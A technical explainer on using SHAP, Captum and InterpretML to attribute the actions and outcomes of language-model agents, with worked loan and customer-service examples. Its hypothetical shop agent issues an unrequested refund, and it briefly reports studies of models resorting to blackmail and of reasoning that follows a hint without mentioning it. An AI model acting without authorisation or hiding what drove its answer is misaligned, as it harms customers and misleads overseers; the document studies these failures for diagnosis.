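# Using SHAP, Captum and InterpretML to explain AI agents built on language models

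## What the three tools compute, and what an agent does

SHAP, Captum and InterpretML are open-source Python libraries for explaining the output of machine-learning models. They were designed for models that take one input and return one output. For example, if a bank's model uses an applicant's details to produce a credit score, the library returns a number for each detail, such as income or existing debt. An attribution is a set of such numbers, which measure how much each part of an input or a system counted towards a chosen output.

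Language models now do a good deal of work as agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It reads a context, chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task ends. Its actions may include searching a database, writing a note or sending a payment. People who run agents want to know which parts of what an agent read led to its actions, and that sounds much like the question about the credit score. Whether the same methods can answer it depends on what they compute and how an agent chooses its actions.

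"Library" is a less confusing word for SHAP, Captum and InterpretML than "tool", which many people use. In discussions of agents, a tool is an outside function that the agent can call, such as a search or a refund.

### Who made the libraries, and for which models

SHAP began at the University of Washington. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing explanation methods share one mathematical form, proved that only one set of scores of that form has three properties they considered desirable, and published code to estimate those scores. SHAP can explain any model that it can query, and it has faster routines ("explainers") for decision trees, linear models and neural networks. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the main changes in version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, concern compiled code and the build system, and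 the newest explainer, Coalition, dates from June 2025. Coalition scores features that the user has sorted into nested groups.

Captum is Meta's tool for explaining models written in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. The paper that introduced it, *Captum* (2020), describes two families of methods. Gradient methods use the derivatives of the model's output, and perturbation methods change the input and compare the outputs. Captum can score input features, single neurons or whole layers. Its *Tutorials* start with a small network trained on the Titanic passenger list and also cover image classifiers, recommender systems, models that combine text with images, and the language model Llama 2, for which Captum has special functions. Version 0.9.0 is dated 17 April 2026 in *captum*, the list of releases on the package index piwheels. It needs Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later,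 and Meta no longer supports the old visual front end, Captum Insights, according to Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*.

InterpretML, Microsoft's library, offers two approaches, glassbox models and blackbox explainers (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, *InterpretML*, 2019). A glassbox model, such as a short decision tree, has workings that a person can read directly. A blackbox explainer takes an existing model of any kind and explains it from outside. The documentation lists four glassbox families (explainable boosting machines, piecewise linear regression, linear models and decision trees), four blackbox explainers, including SHAP and LIME, and versions of the boosting machine that protect the privacy of the training data. Nearly all of the library takes tabular data as input, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. Version 0.7.7, released on 14 March 2026, added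 support for Python 3.14 and made predictions faster (NewReleases, *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7*, 2026).

### Shapley values, worked on a loan

Take a bank whose model scores loan applications from two features, income and existing debt. (The bank and its numbers are fictional.) For one applicant the score depends as follows on what the model knows:

| Known features | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
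| Income only | 0.50 |
| Debt only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.30 |

The applicant's actual score is 0.30, while someone the bank knows nothing about would score 0.20. How much of the 0.10 difference is due to income, and how much to debt?

Each row of the table is a coalition, the set of parts that stay in place in one test while the rest are replaced. The value function, written $v$, gives each coalition a number. Here that number is the model's score, though it could be any quantity of interest.

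The effect of income depends on when it arrives. Added to nothing, income lifts the score from 0.20 to 0.50. Added when the bank already knows the debt, it lifts the score from 0.10 to 0.30, which is a smaller step. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, working on how players in a joint venture should share the proceeds, proposed averaging over every order in which the players could join. Two features have two orders:

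| Order of arrival | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Debt, then income | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.15 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to the change of 0.10. In general, for a set $D$ of $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

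The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that lacks feature $i$, and the difference at the end is what $i$ adds to that coalition. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, since those members can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways and the features after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. In the loan example, both fractions are one half.

Income alone adds 0.30 and debt alone subtracts 0.10, so if the two worked independently the score would be 0.40, but the model gives 0.30. The 0.10 shortfall comes from the combination of the two, and Shapley's averaging subtracts half of it from each feature's contribution (0.30 − 0.05 for income, −0.10 − 0.05 for debt). Leave-one-out, called feature ablation in Captum, takes less computation. It removes one feature at a time from the full input and records the change in the score. On the loan it gives +0.20 for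 income and −0.20 for debt, which sum to zero because it subtracts the full shortfall from each feature.

Lundberg and Lee set three conditions for an attribution. Local accuracy requires the base value and the scores to add up to the model's output, as in 0.20 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.30. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature missing from the explained input. Under consistency, if the bank retrains its model so that income adds at least as much as before to every coalition, income's score must not fall. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that local accuracy and consistency have older names in game theory, additivity and monotonicity.

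*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists a different set of axioms: efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency is the summing-up property described above. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that add the same amount to every coalition. Linearity makes the scores for a sum of two models equal to the sum of their scores. Textbooks usually add a fourth axiom, which gives a score of zero to any feature that never changes the output.

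Lundberg and Lee set three conditions for explanations that add a base value and one number for each feature present, and proved that only the Shapley values meet them. The proof takes the value function $v$ as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states explicitly that the attribution is unique for a fixed $v$ and that the choice of $v$ remains open.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every coalition, and $n$ features have $2^n$ coalitions. Ten features have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. Captum's Shapley Value Sampling therefore draws random orders of the features. For each order, it starts from the baseline (whatever stands in for the absent features), adds the features one at a time and records each change in the output. It then averages each feature's changes over all the orders drawn. The estimate is unbiased, and drawing more orders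 tends to bring it closer to the exact value. For decision trees, SHAP computes the values much faster by using the tree's branching structure.

### LIME, and how SHAP borrowed from it

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a year older than SHAP and starts from a different idea. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned that a complicated model may be roughly linear close to a single case, even if it is far from linear elsewhere. So they fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complicated one, only around that case.

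For a text the procedure goes like this. Represent the text by a list of ones, one for each distinct word. Make several thousand altered copies by switching random words to zero, which deletes them. Run the original model on every copy. Then fit a linear model that predicts those outputs from the zeros and ones, counting the copies nearest to the original most heavily and using no more than a set number of words. The coefficients are the attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

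$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $x$ the case to explain, $z$ an altered copy and $z'$ its list of zeros and ones. $D$ measures the distance between copy and original, $\sigma$ sets how far the neighbourhood extends, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated surrogates.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the held-out posts. LIME put weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure alone would not have shown that the classifier was using these words. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

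In the loan example, suppose the full application has weight 1 and each hidden feature halves the weight. The best-fitting line then has coefficients of +0.233 for income and −0.167 for debt. These lie between the Shapley values and the leave-one-out scores because cases near the full application count more. They sum to about 0.07 instead of 0.10.

Lundberg and Lee noticed that a different choice of weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. With $M$ features, of which $|z'|$ are present, the weight has to be

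$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

with no penalty for complexity. This is Kernel SHAP. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty coalition and to the full one, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly at both. In the loan example that fixes the base value at 0.20 and makes the two coefficients sum to 0.10, leaving one number to find. If income's coefficient is $a$, debt's is $0.10 - a$. The "income only" row would fit perfectly with $a = 0.30$ and the "debt only" row with $a = 0.20$. The two rows have equal weight, so least squares settles on 0.25, the Shapley value. The advantage over sampling orders is economy, because one regression estimates all the scores together and needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy.

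### Integrated gradients

Kernel SHAP and LIME need only the model's outputs. Someone who has the network itself can also compute its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Using the gradient at the input as the attribution can assign zero to a feature that mattered a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

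Their remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way. Choose a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, draw a straight line from it to the actual input $x$, and add up the gradients on that line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the function that flattens out, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the function's output.

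The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. An input that does not affect the function gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of each function's scores. Other paths from baseline to input share these properties, but the straight line is the only single path that also guarantees equal scores for two inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

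To apply integrated gradients to the loan, we can let income and debt each run from 0 (unknown) to 1 (known) and connect the four scores with the smooth function $0.20 + 0.30x_1 - 0.10x_2 - 0.10x_1x_2$. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal $\alpha$, so income's gradient is $0.30 - 0.10\alpha$, which integrates to 0.25. Debt's integrates to −0.15. These results match the Shapley values, but the two methods do not agree for every function. For example, take $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is smaller all along the line, while the Shapley values, which average over orders, give each number one half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

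In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. To check completeness, Captum can return the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output, called the convergence delta. Its documentation recommends using more points when the gap is large.

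### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) does away with the separate explanation. It is a predictive model in its own right, and its structure is simple enough to read:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}(x_i, x_j)$$

The prediction starts from an intercept $\beta_0$. Each feature $x_j$ adds $f_j(x_j)$, which depends only on that feature, and the optional last sum adds terms for selected pairs of features. The link function $g$ adapts the formula to the kind of outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is normally the logarithm of the odds.

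Training builds the functions $f_j$ from many small decision trees. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes a procedure that cycles through the features repeatedly, making a tiny correction with one feature at a time. The corrections are so small that the order of the features does not matter. The procedure can then detect pairs of features that need a joint term, and InterpretML includes such pairs by default. Each term ends up as a lookup table, so a plot of $f_{\text{age}}$ against age shows everything the model does with age, apart from any joint terms that include it.

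Suppose the bank trains an EBM, and for the same applicant it has an intercept of −1.39, an income term of +1.39, a debt term of −0.81 and a pair term of −0.04. They sum to −0.85, which is the log-odds of a score of 0.30. The model computes its score from these terms, so the explanation requires no estimation. Because the terms are in log-odds, the income term is not an amount of probability.

A model can be readable without losing much accuracy. Nori and colleagues compared explainable boosting machines (EBMs) with four standard methods on five datasets, using AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). With default settings, the EBM came first or tied for first on four datasets. On the fifth, which covered credit-card fraud, it scored 0.975, while XGBoost, a popular tree method, scored 0.981 and logistic regression scored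 0.979.

### A meaning for "absent"

Saying that income counted for +0.25 means comparing the score with what it would have been without income. Sundararajan and colleagues relate this to how people assign blame, since anyone who names a cause has some idea of what would have happened without it. But most models require a value for every feature, and a neural network for images cannot run on a picture with missing pixels. So each method puts something in place of the missing feature, and this substitute is called the baseline.

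For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee define the value of a coalition as the model's average output over inputs that share the known features. If the bank knows that someone has a high income but knows nothing about their debt, this means averaging over the debts of people with high incomes. The usual shortcut treats the features as independent and averages over everybody's debts. According to an older release note reproduced by Safety CLI, SHAP keeps the ways of hiding a feature in a separate module from the algorithms. LIME deletes words from texts and greys out patches of images. Integrated gradients starts from a black image or, for text, from a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. An EBM removes nothing at prediction time, but its terms still need a zero point. InterpretML centres each term on its average over the training data, so zero means an average contribution.

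The choice of what "absent" means changes the Shapley values. Suppose "debt absent" means "no debt" instead of "average debt". The bank's model might then give 0.25 with income unknown and no debt, and 0.60 with the applicant's income and no debt, while the two rows with the applicant's debt stay at 0.10 and 0.30. The Shapley values become +0.275 for income and −0.225 for debt, which sum to the rise of 0.05 from 0.25 to 0.30. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but debt looks worse because the applicant is now compared with someone who has none.

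For each method, the table lists the main places to find it and the usual substitute. The locations are based on the class names in Captum's *API Reference* and the InterpretML documentation.

| Method | Where to find it | What stands in for an absent part |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | SHAP (Kernel, Tree, Permutation and other explainers); Captum (Shapley Value Sampling, KernelShap); InterpretML (ShapKernel, ShapTree) | Values from a background dataset, or a baseline that the user supplies |
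| LIME | Captum (Lime); InterpretML (LimeTabular) | Deleted words, greyed-out patches, resampled table entries |
| Integrated gradients | Captum | A baseline input, often all zeros |
| Leave-one-out | Captum (Feature Ablation) | A baseline value for the one removed feature |
| Explainable boosting machine | InterpretML | The term's average contribution, set to zero |

### The agent loop

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "static paradigm" for the approach described so far, which explains one output of a fixed mapping $y = f(x)$ for one input. An agent produces a trajectory, and the paper attributes success and failure to the trajectory as a whole.

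A run starts when the program around the language model assembles a first context, which usually contains the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads this and generates text, which may be a call to a tool, a message to the user or a line of reasoning. If it is a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the call and its result to the context, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the agent gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

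Write $c_t$ for the context before the agent's $t$-th action, $a_t$ for the action and $r_t$ for the result. An action together with its result is a step. After $T$ steps the run has an outcome $y$, for instance 1 if the agent did what the user needed and 0 if it did not. The trajectory is the ordered record

$$\tau = (c_1, a_1, r_1,\; c_2, a_2, r_2,\; \ldots,\; c_T, a_T, r_T,\; y)$$

Chaduvula and colleagues use a similar notation, with an internal state in place of the context and an observation in place of the result. A context has the practical advantage that a program can save it as text. In the simplest design each context is the previous one with the latest step attached:

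$$c_{t+1} = c_t + a_t + r_t$$

where the plus sign means joining texts end to end. Agents that run for a long time also shorten or summarise old material, and some read notes that earlier runs left in storage.

The model does not settle on an action in one go. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the program picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the action is complete. The log-probability of an action, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that stretch of text, is therefore a sum over its tokens $a_{t,1}, a_{t,2}, \ldots$:

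$$\log p(a_t \mid c_t) = \sum_k \log p(a_{t,k} \mid c_t, a_{t,1}, \ldots, a_{t,k-1})$$

The chance of a whole run combines the model's part with the world's:

$$P(a_1, r_1, \ldots, a_T, r_T \mid c_1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid c_t)\; q(r_t \mid c_t, a_t)$$

The factor $q$ covers everything outside the model. A lookup in an unchanged database returns the same record each time, so its $q$ is 1. A customer's reply is much harder to predict, so its $q$ is below 1. Two runs that start from the same context can diverge at any factor below 1, and their contexts differ from then on.

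### A refund nobody asked for

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. The agent can read stored notes from earlier conversations, look up orders, issue refunds and send replies. A customer asks where a late parcel is.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the stored notes | A note that customers rated refunds highly |
| 2 | Look up the order | The order is paid; the parcel is late and still in transit |
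| 3 | Write a line of reasoning: the parcel is late, and a refund would leave the customer satisfied | None, but the line joins the context |
| 4 | Issue a refund | The payment system confirms it |

The run ends there. The customer has received a refund they did not ask for and still does not know where the parcel is, so the outcome $y$ is 0. The agent had everything it needed for a correct reply after step 2.

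In the notation above, the refund is $a_4$, which the agent chose after reading the context $c_4$. That context contains the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's question, the calls that fetched the note and the order record, the note and record themselves, and the line of reasoning. Only the first three were there when the run began.

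## Choosing the question and seeing which assumptions fail

The shop's manager could ask three questions. The first is why the agent issued the refund at step 4 instead of sending a reply. The second is why the conversation ended badly, with the customer still wondering where the parcel was. The third is what failed conversations have in common, which may matter more to the manager than this one conversation if the shop has records of a thousand. Every attribution needs an output to explain, a list of parts to divide it among and a value function, and the three questions differ in all of these.

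### An action, an outcome or a pattern

The action question is about $a_4$, the refund itself. The parts are pieces of the context $c_4$, such as the note, the order record and the line of reasoning, and the value of a coalition is the probability of the refund when only those pieces remain:

$$v(S) = p(\text{refund} \mid c_4 \text{ with only the pieces in } S)$$

This is the closest relative of the loan example, since one text goes in and one probability comes out.

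The outcome question is about $y$, the success or failure of the run. The parts are whatever could have sent the run elsewhere: a stored note, an instruction, a tool, an earlier action. After any such change the agent may do something new, so the value of a coalition is an average over complete runs:

$$v(S) = E[\,y \mid \text{the agent runs with only the parts in } S\,]$$

Answering the action question may not answer this one. Suppose that without the note, the agent closes the conversation with an apology instead of issuing a refund. The note then explains the refund, but the customer would have been no better informed without it.

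For the pattern question, each run becomes one row of a table. The columns might record the number of steps, whether the agent called the refund tool and whether it misread a record. A surrogate model learns to predict $y$ from the row, and the value of a coalition of columns is the surrogate's average prediction when only those columns are known. SHAP and InterpretML were made for tables like this, but the resulting scores describe the runs as a group. Chaduvula and colleagues found that such scores did not reliably show which constraint a particular failed run had violated.

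### The same split in reinforcement learning

Researchers met the same ambiguity with much simpler agents in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by collecting rewards. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates behaviour (how the agent acts), outcomes (what its actions lead to) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes, by the agent or an observer). Each has its own value function, and Beechey, Smith and Şimşek argue that earlier Shapley work often conflated the three.

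Their running example is a self-driving car that reads road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles. In one version the car follows the arrow, ignores the distance, and turns at random if it cannot see the arrow. Left and right happen to lead to the destination by equally long routes. Each move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the two-move trip is worth 8. From the second junction, one move from the end, it is worth 9. At the first junction the Shapley values are:

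| What the scores explain | Arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the probability of turning right | +0.50 | 0 |
| Outcome: the points the car can expect | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: an observer's estimate of those points | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1 but adds nothing to the outcome, because a left turn would have been just as good. An observer who doesn't know where the car is would estimate 8.5 points, the average over the two junctions. From either half of the sign, the observer can tell that the car is at the first junction, where the trip is worth 8 points. The two halves therefore share the difference of −0.5, so the distance gets a score for prediction even though the car never uses it.

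As the prediction row shows, a part can score highly without influencing anything. This can also happen with the pattern question, although that question concerns many runs and Beechey and colleagues' predictions concern one state at a time. If long conversations fail more often, for example, length will predict failure well, but cutting conversations short might not help anyone.

Their method is hard to carry over to language models. To hide part of a state, they average the agent's action probabilities over the states it visits that share the remaining features. This works for games such as their version of Minesweeper, which has about 175,000 states and was chosen to test the feasible limits of exact calculation. But a long context almost never recurs word for word, so there is usually nothing to average over, and the analyst has to delete or replace text instead.

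The other difficulty concerns outcomes. Beechey and colleagues hide a feature only in the state under study and let the agent see everything in all other states. The car then passes the sign, but the note stays in the refund agent's context at every later step. Anyone who hides the note at step 3 must therefore decide whether to put it back at step 4.

### Where a failure starts

The kind of failure also affects which question is worth asking. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues distinguish surface-level from trajectory-level failures. In a surface-level failure, the agent picks a sensible action but writes it incorrectly, as when a web agent in their example left out a closing bracket. In a trajectory-level failure, the actions are well formed but the agent set out to do the wrong thing. In their example, an agent asked to find a footballer's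 statistics on espn.com instead searched Google for the player and clicked through to Wikipedia.

The action question is probably enough to explain the missing bracket, but it would mislead for the trip to Wikipedia. The click made sense given the search results on the screen, so an attribution of the click would point to those results. The mistake came one step earlier, when the agent left the name of the site out of its search.

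The refund is a trajectory-level failure too. The call to the payment system was well formed and followed from the reasoning before it. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) sketch a longer chain, in which a misperception at step $t$ constrains the reasoning at $t+2$, influences the choice of tool at $t+4$ and produces a visible failure only at $t+7$. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which changes a step of a failed run and lets the agent continue from there, the step at which an agent carries out a harmful action is usually not the step at which it decided to do so.

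Even within a single step, an agent's decision can come before the text it writes. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent that sometimes tried to use page elements that did not exist. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The classifier predicted these invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80.

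### What the classic methods take for granted

The loan model met five conditions that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients rely on in their usual form. It was one fixed function, it had a fixed list of inputs, its output was one number, that output was repeatable, and the analyst could treat the inputs as if none caused another. An agent strains all five, some more than others. (Zhu and colleagues add that most coalitions of an agent's modules have no meaningful value.)

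Within one step, the language model is still a fixed function because its weights do not change between queries, so $p(a_t \mid c_t)$ is well defined and SHAP or Captum can work with it. But a whole run also depends on databases, websites and customers. As Aghzal and colleagues point out, a web agent can perform identical computations before and after a site updates its content and still get different outcomes. An attribution over the model's inputs cannot account for that difference.

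The list of inputs is less stable. Income and debt are the same two columns for every applicant, whereas $c_4$ contains parts that did not exist at step 1. The same information may also appear in several places. In their study of invented actions, Aghzal and colleagues gave the agent a list of the valid actions on each page. Of the 2,071 actions they recorded, 32.6% were not on the list. They then corrupted the model's representation of the list with random noise at steps where the agent had chosen correctly. The choice changed only when the list was the agent's sole source. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier in the run and recovered it from its history. Leave-one-out would give the list a score near zero at those steps, even if the agent had originally taken the value from an earlier list of valid actions.

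An action is a piece of text, so someone has to turn it into a number before any of the methods can start. The choice matters. The probability of the exact refund call depends on every character in it, including the order number, and an attribution may credit the order record mainly because the agent copied the number from there. The probability that the agent calls the refund tool at all avoids this. A comparison is often more useful still. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the question for an agent is why it took this action now, relative to the alternatives it had. For the refund, that could be

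$$\log p(\text{refund} \mid c_4) - \log p(\text{reply} \mid c_4)$$

which leaves out anything that made both actions more likely by the same factor.

Repeatability fails because the program draws tokens at random. From the same context, the agent might issue a refund nine times in ten and otherwise send a reply, but the record contains only one of those draws. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single sampled reasoning text is inadequate for claims about causes. They drew 100 continuations for each sentence they examined in a test scenario where models resorted to blackmail. The outcome question requires this repeated sampling, but the action question often doesn't, because the model can assign a probability to a given text without generating it.

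That leaves the condition that inputs do not cause one another, which needs a worked example.

### Two correct effects for one note

Suppose the probability of a refund at step 4 depends as follows on what is in the context. The numbers are illustrative.

| In the context | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|
| Note and reasoning | 0.90 |
| Note only | 0.60 |
| Reasoning only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

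Fixed-text attribution edits the recorded context of one action and leaves everything the agent wrote earlier unchanged. Deleting the note this way lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, so the note looks almost irrelevant.

But the agent wrote its reasoning after reading the note, and the reasoning is still there. Re-run attribution changes something and lets the agent act again from that point. Say that the agent writes the line of reasoning with probability 0.95 when it has read the note and 0.10 when it has not, and that nothing else about the run changes. The refund rates are then

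$$\text{with the note:}\quad 0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.885$$

$$\text{without the note:}\quad 0.10 \times 0.88 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.133$$

and the effect of the note is 0.752.

Both figures are right. The 0.02 figure applies if an engineer proposes a filter that strips stored notes from the context just before any payment. The agent has already written its reasoning by then, so the filter would stop very few refunds. The 0.752 figure applies if the shop is considering deleting the note from storage, which would cut refunds in this situation from about 89 in 100 to about 13.

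Shapley values on the fixed text give the note 0.285, the average of the 0.55 it adds when it comes first and the 0.02 it adds when it comes second. The reasoning gets 0.565. The note now looks more important than it did under leave-one-out, but the four probabilities still don't show that the reasoning would probably have been missing without the note. That information is in the 0.95 and the 0.10, and testing more coalitions of the recorded text cannot supply it.

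The reasoning also has more than one effect, adding 0.30 with the note in place and 0.83 without it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes this distinction when testing reasoning steps, measuring a step's effect once with the preceding steps intact and once with small changes to all of them.

Statisticians would call 0.752 the total effect and the reasoning a mediator, something that passes on part of the influence. As *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) explains, a direct effect travels by pathways other than the mediator, and an indirect effect goes through it. The 0.02 is a direct effect with the reasoning held in place. Now hold the reasoning at the frequency it would have without the note, one run in ten. Adding the note then lifts the refund rate from 0.133 to

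$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.60 = 0.630$$

which is a direct effect of 0.497. Letting the reasoning become more frequent contributes the remaining 0.255. The direct effect is so much larger here because the note and the reasoning can stand in for each other, and in most of these runs the reasoning is missing. An explanation that reports a direct effect therefore has to say what it held fixed.

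Real models show the same pattern. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, kept only the opening sentences of that reasoning, and let the model continue from there 100 times for each cut-off point. The model still favoured the hinted answer, and this preference usually grew stronger as they kept more of the old reasoning.

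The researchers selected cases where the hint had worked, so the experiment cannot show how common this is. It does show that text written under the influence of a hint can pass that influence on after the hint is gone, which fixed-text attribution misses.

An agent re-run without a line of reasoning may write it again in other words, and Macar and colleagues had to resample repeatedly to keep some ideas out. The new run can also diverge from the original very quickly. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the chosen action from the web agent's list, the agent invented an action in 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step. Re-runs are therefore better for comparing how often an action or outcome occurs than for matching one run to another step by step.

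The equivalent for behaviour that shows up in a single response is to edit the prompt and ask again. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it with such edits.

### When one feature causes another

People who explain models of tabular data had this argument years before agents were common. They disagreed about how to handle a hidden value, such as a person's debt. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over the debts of people with similar incomes, while the usual shortcut averages over everybody's debts.

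Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the shortcut is the correct method. A model might return $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$, with data in which the two are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. For a case where both are 1, averaging over similar cases gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of 0.25, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Averaging over all cases gives it zero, which seems right for an input the model never uses.

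Their reasoning depends on distinguishing features in the world from the numbers fed to the algorithm. In the world, a low income may lead to debt. But anyone can change one of these numbers in the algorithm's input without changing the other, so we don't need to know how the features influence each other to explain the algorithm. Fixed-text attribution treats a context in much the same way, as a text in which any part can change while the rest stays the same.

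In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object that Janzing and colleagues' approach ignores root causes. In their example, the season affects the temperature, the temperature affects bike rentals, and a model predicts rentals from the temperature alone. The approach gives the season a score of zero. A winter day and an autumn day at 13 degrees therefore get the same explanation, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

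Their alternative keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value function:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The $do$ notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that we set the features in $S$ to their values, rather than just observe them, and let everything they affect change in response. For example, setting the season changes the likely temperature, but not the other way around.

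We can apply this to the refund. Let the note count as absent when it is missing from storage, and let the reasoning count as absent when the agent is free to write it or not. The refund rates become:

| Parts set in place | Refund rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.133 |
| Note | 0.885 |
| Reasoning | 0.880 |
| Both | 0.900 |

The note's causal Shapley value is 0.386, the average of its re-run effect (0.752) and its fixed-text effect (0.02). The reasoning's value is 0.381, and together the two values account for the rise from 0.133 to 0.900. This divides credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to action because neither the filter nor the deletion would change the refund rate by 0.386.

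A variant called asymmetric Shapley values averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The note then gets the full 0.752 and the reasoning gets 0.015. Heskes and colleagues think this may suit chains of events in time, where people tend to blame the root cause, but they also identify a drawback. If a model returns 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes", the ordinary Shapley values for an output of 1 are 1/4 each. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the scores change to 0 and 1/2, even if neither input influences the other. The parts of an agent's run always occur in some order, and an analyst who mistook that order for a causal one could remove credit from early parts without good reason.

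With tabular data, the analyst often has to assume which feature causes which. With a working agent, the analyst can test this by running it with and without the note and counting how often the reasoning appears. Estimating the links from a recorded run takes less compute. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues estimate the links between parts of a reasoning text from the log-probabilities of later parts. The number of model calls grows only in proportion to the number of parts. Scores from a recorded text can suggest how strongly one part led to the next, but they do not show what the agent would have written without the earlier part.

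### From question to method

The table uses the refund to match each question with an output, a set of parts and a method.

| Question | Output | Parts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which text in front of the agent favoured the refund over a reply? | Log-probability of the refund minus that of the reply | Pieces of the context at step 4 | Fixed-text attribution with Captum or SHAP |
| Would the refund have happened without the note? | Refund rate over repeated runs | The note | Re-run attribution from before the agent reads the note |
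| How much of the note's effect went through the reasoning? | Refund rate with the reasoning held fixed, then left free | The note and the reasoning | Direct and indirect effects, or causal Shapley values |
| Which step led to the bad outcome? | Success rate over repeated runs | The steps of the run | Re-run attribution, as in *Causal Agent Replay* |
| Which tools and instructions does the agent need? | Success rate over a set of tasks | Tools, modules and instructions | Leave-one-out or Shapley values, with new runs for each coalition |
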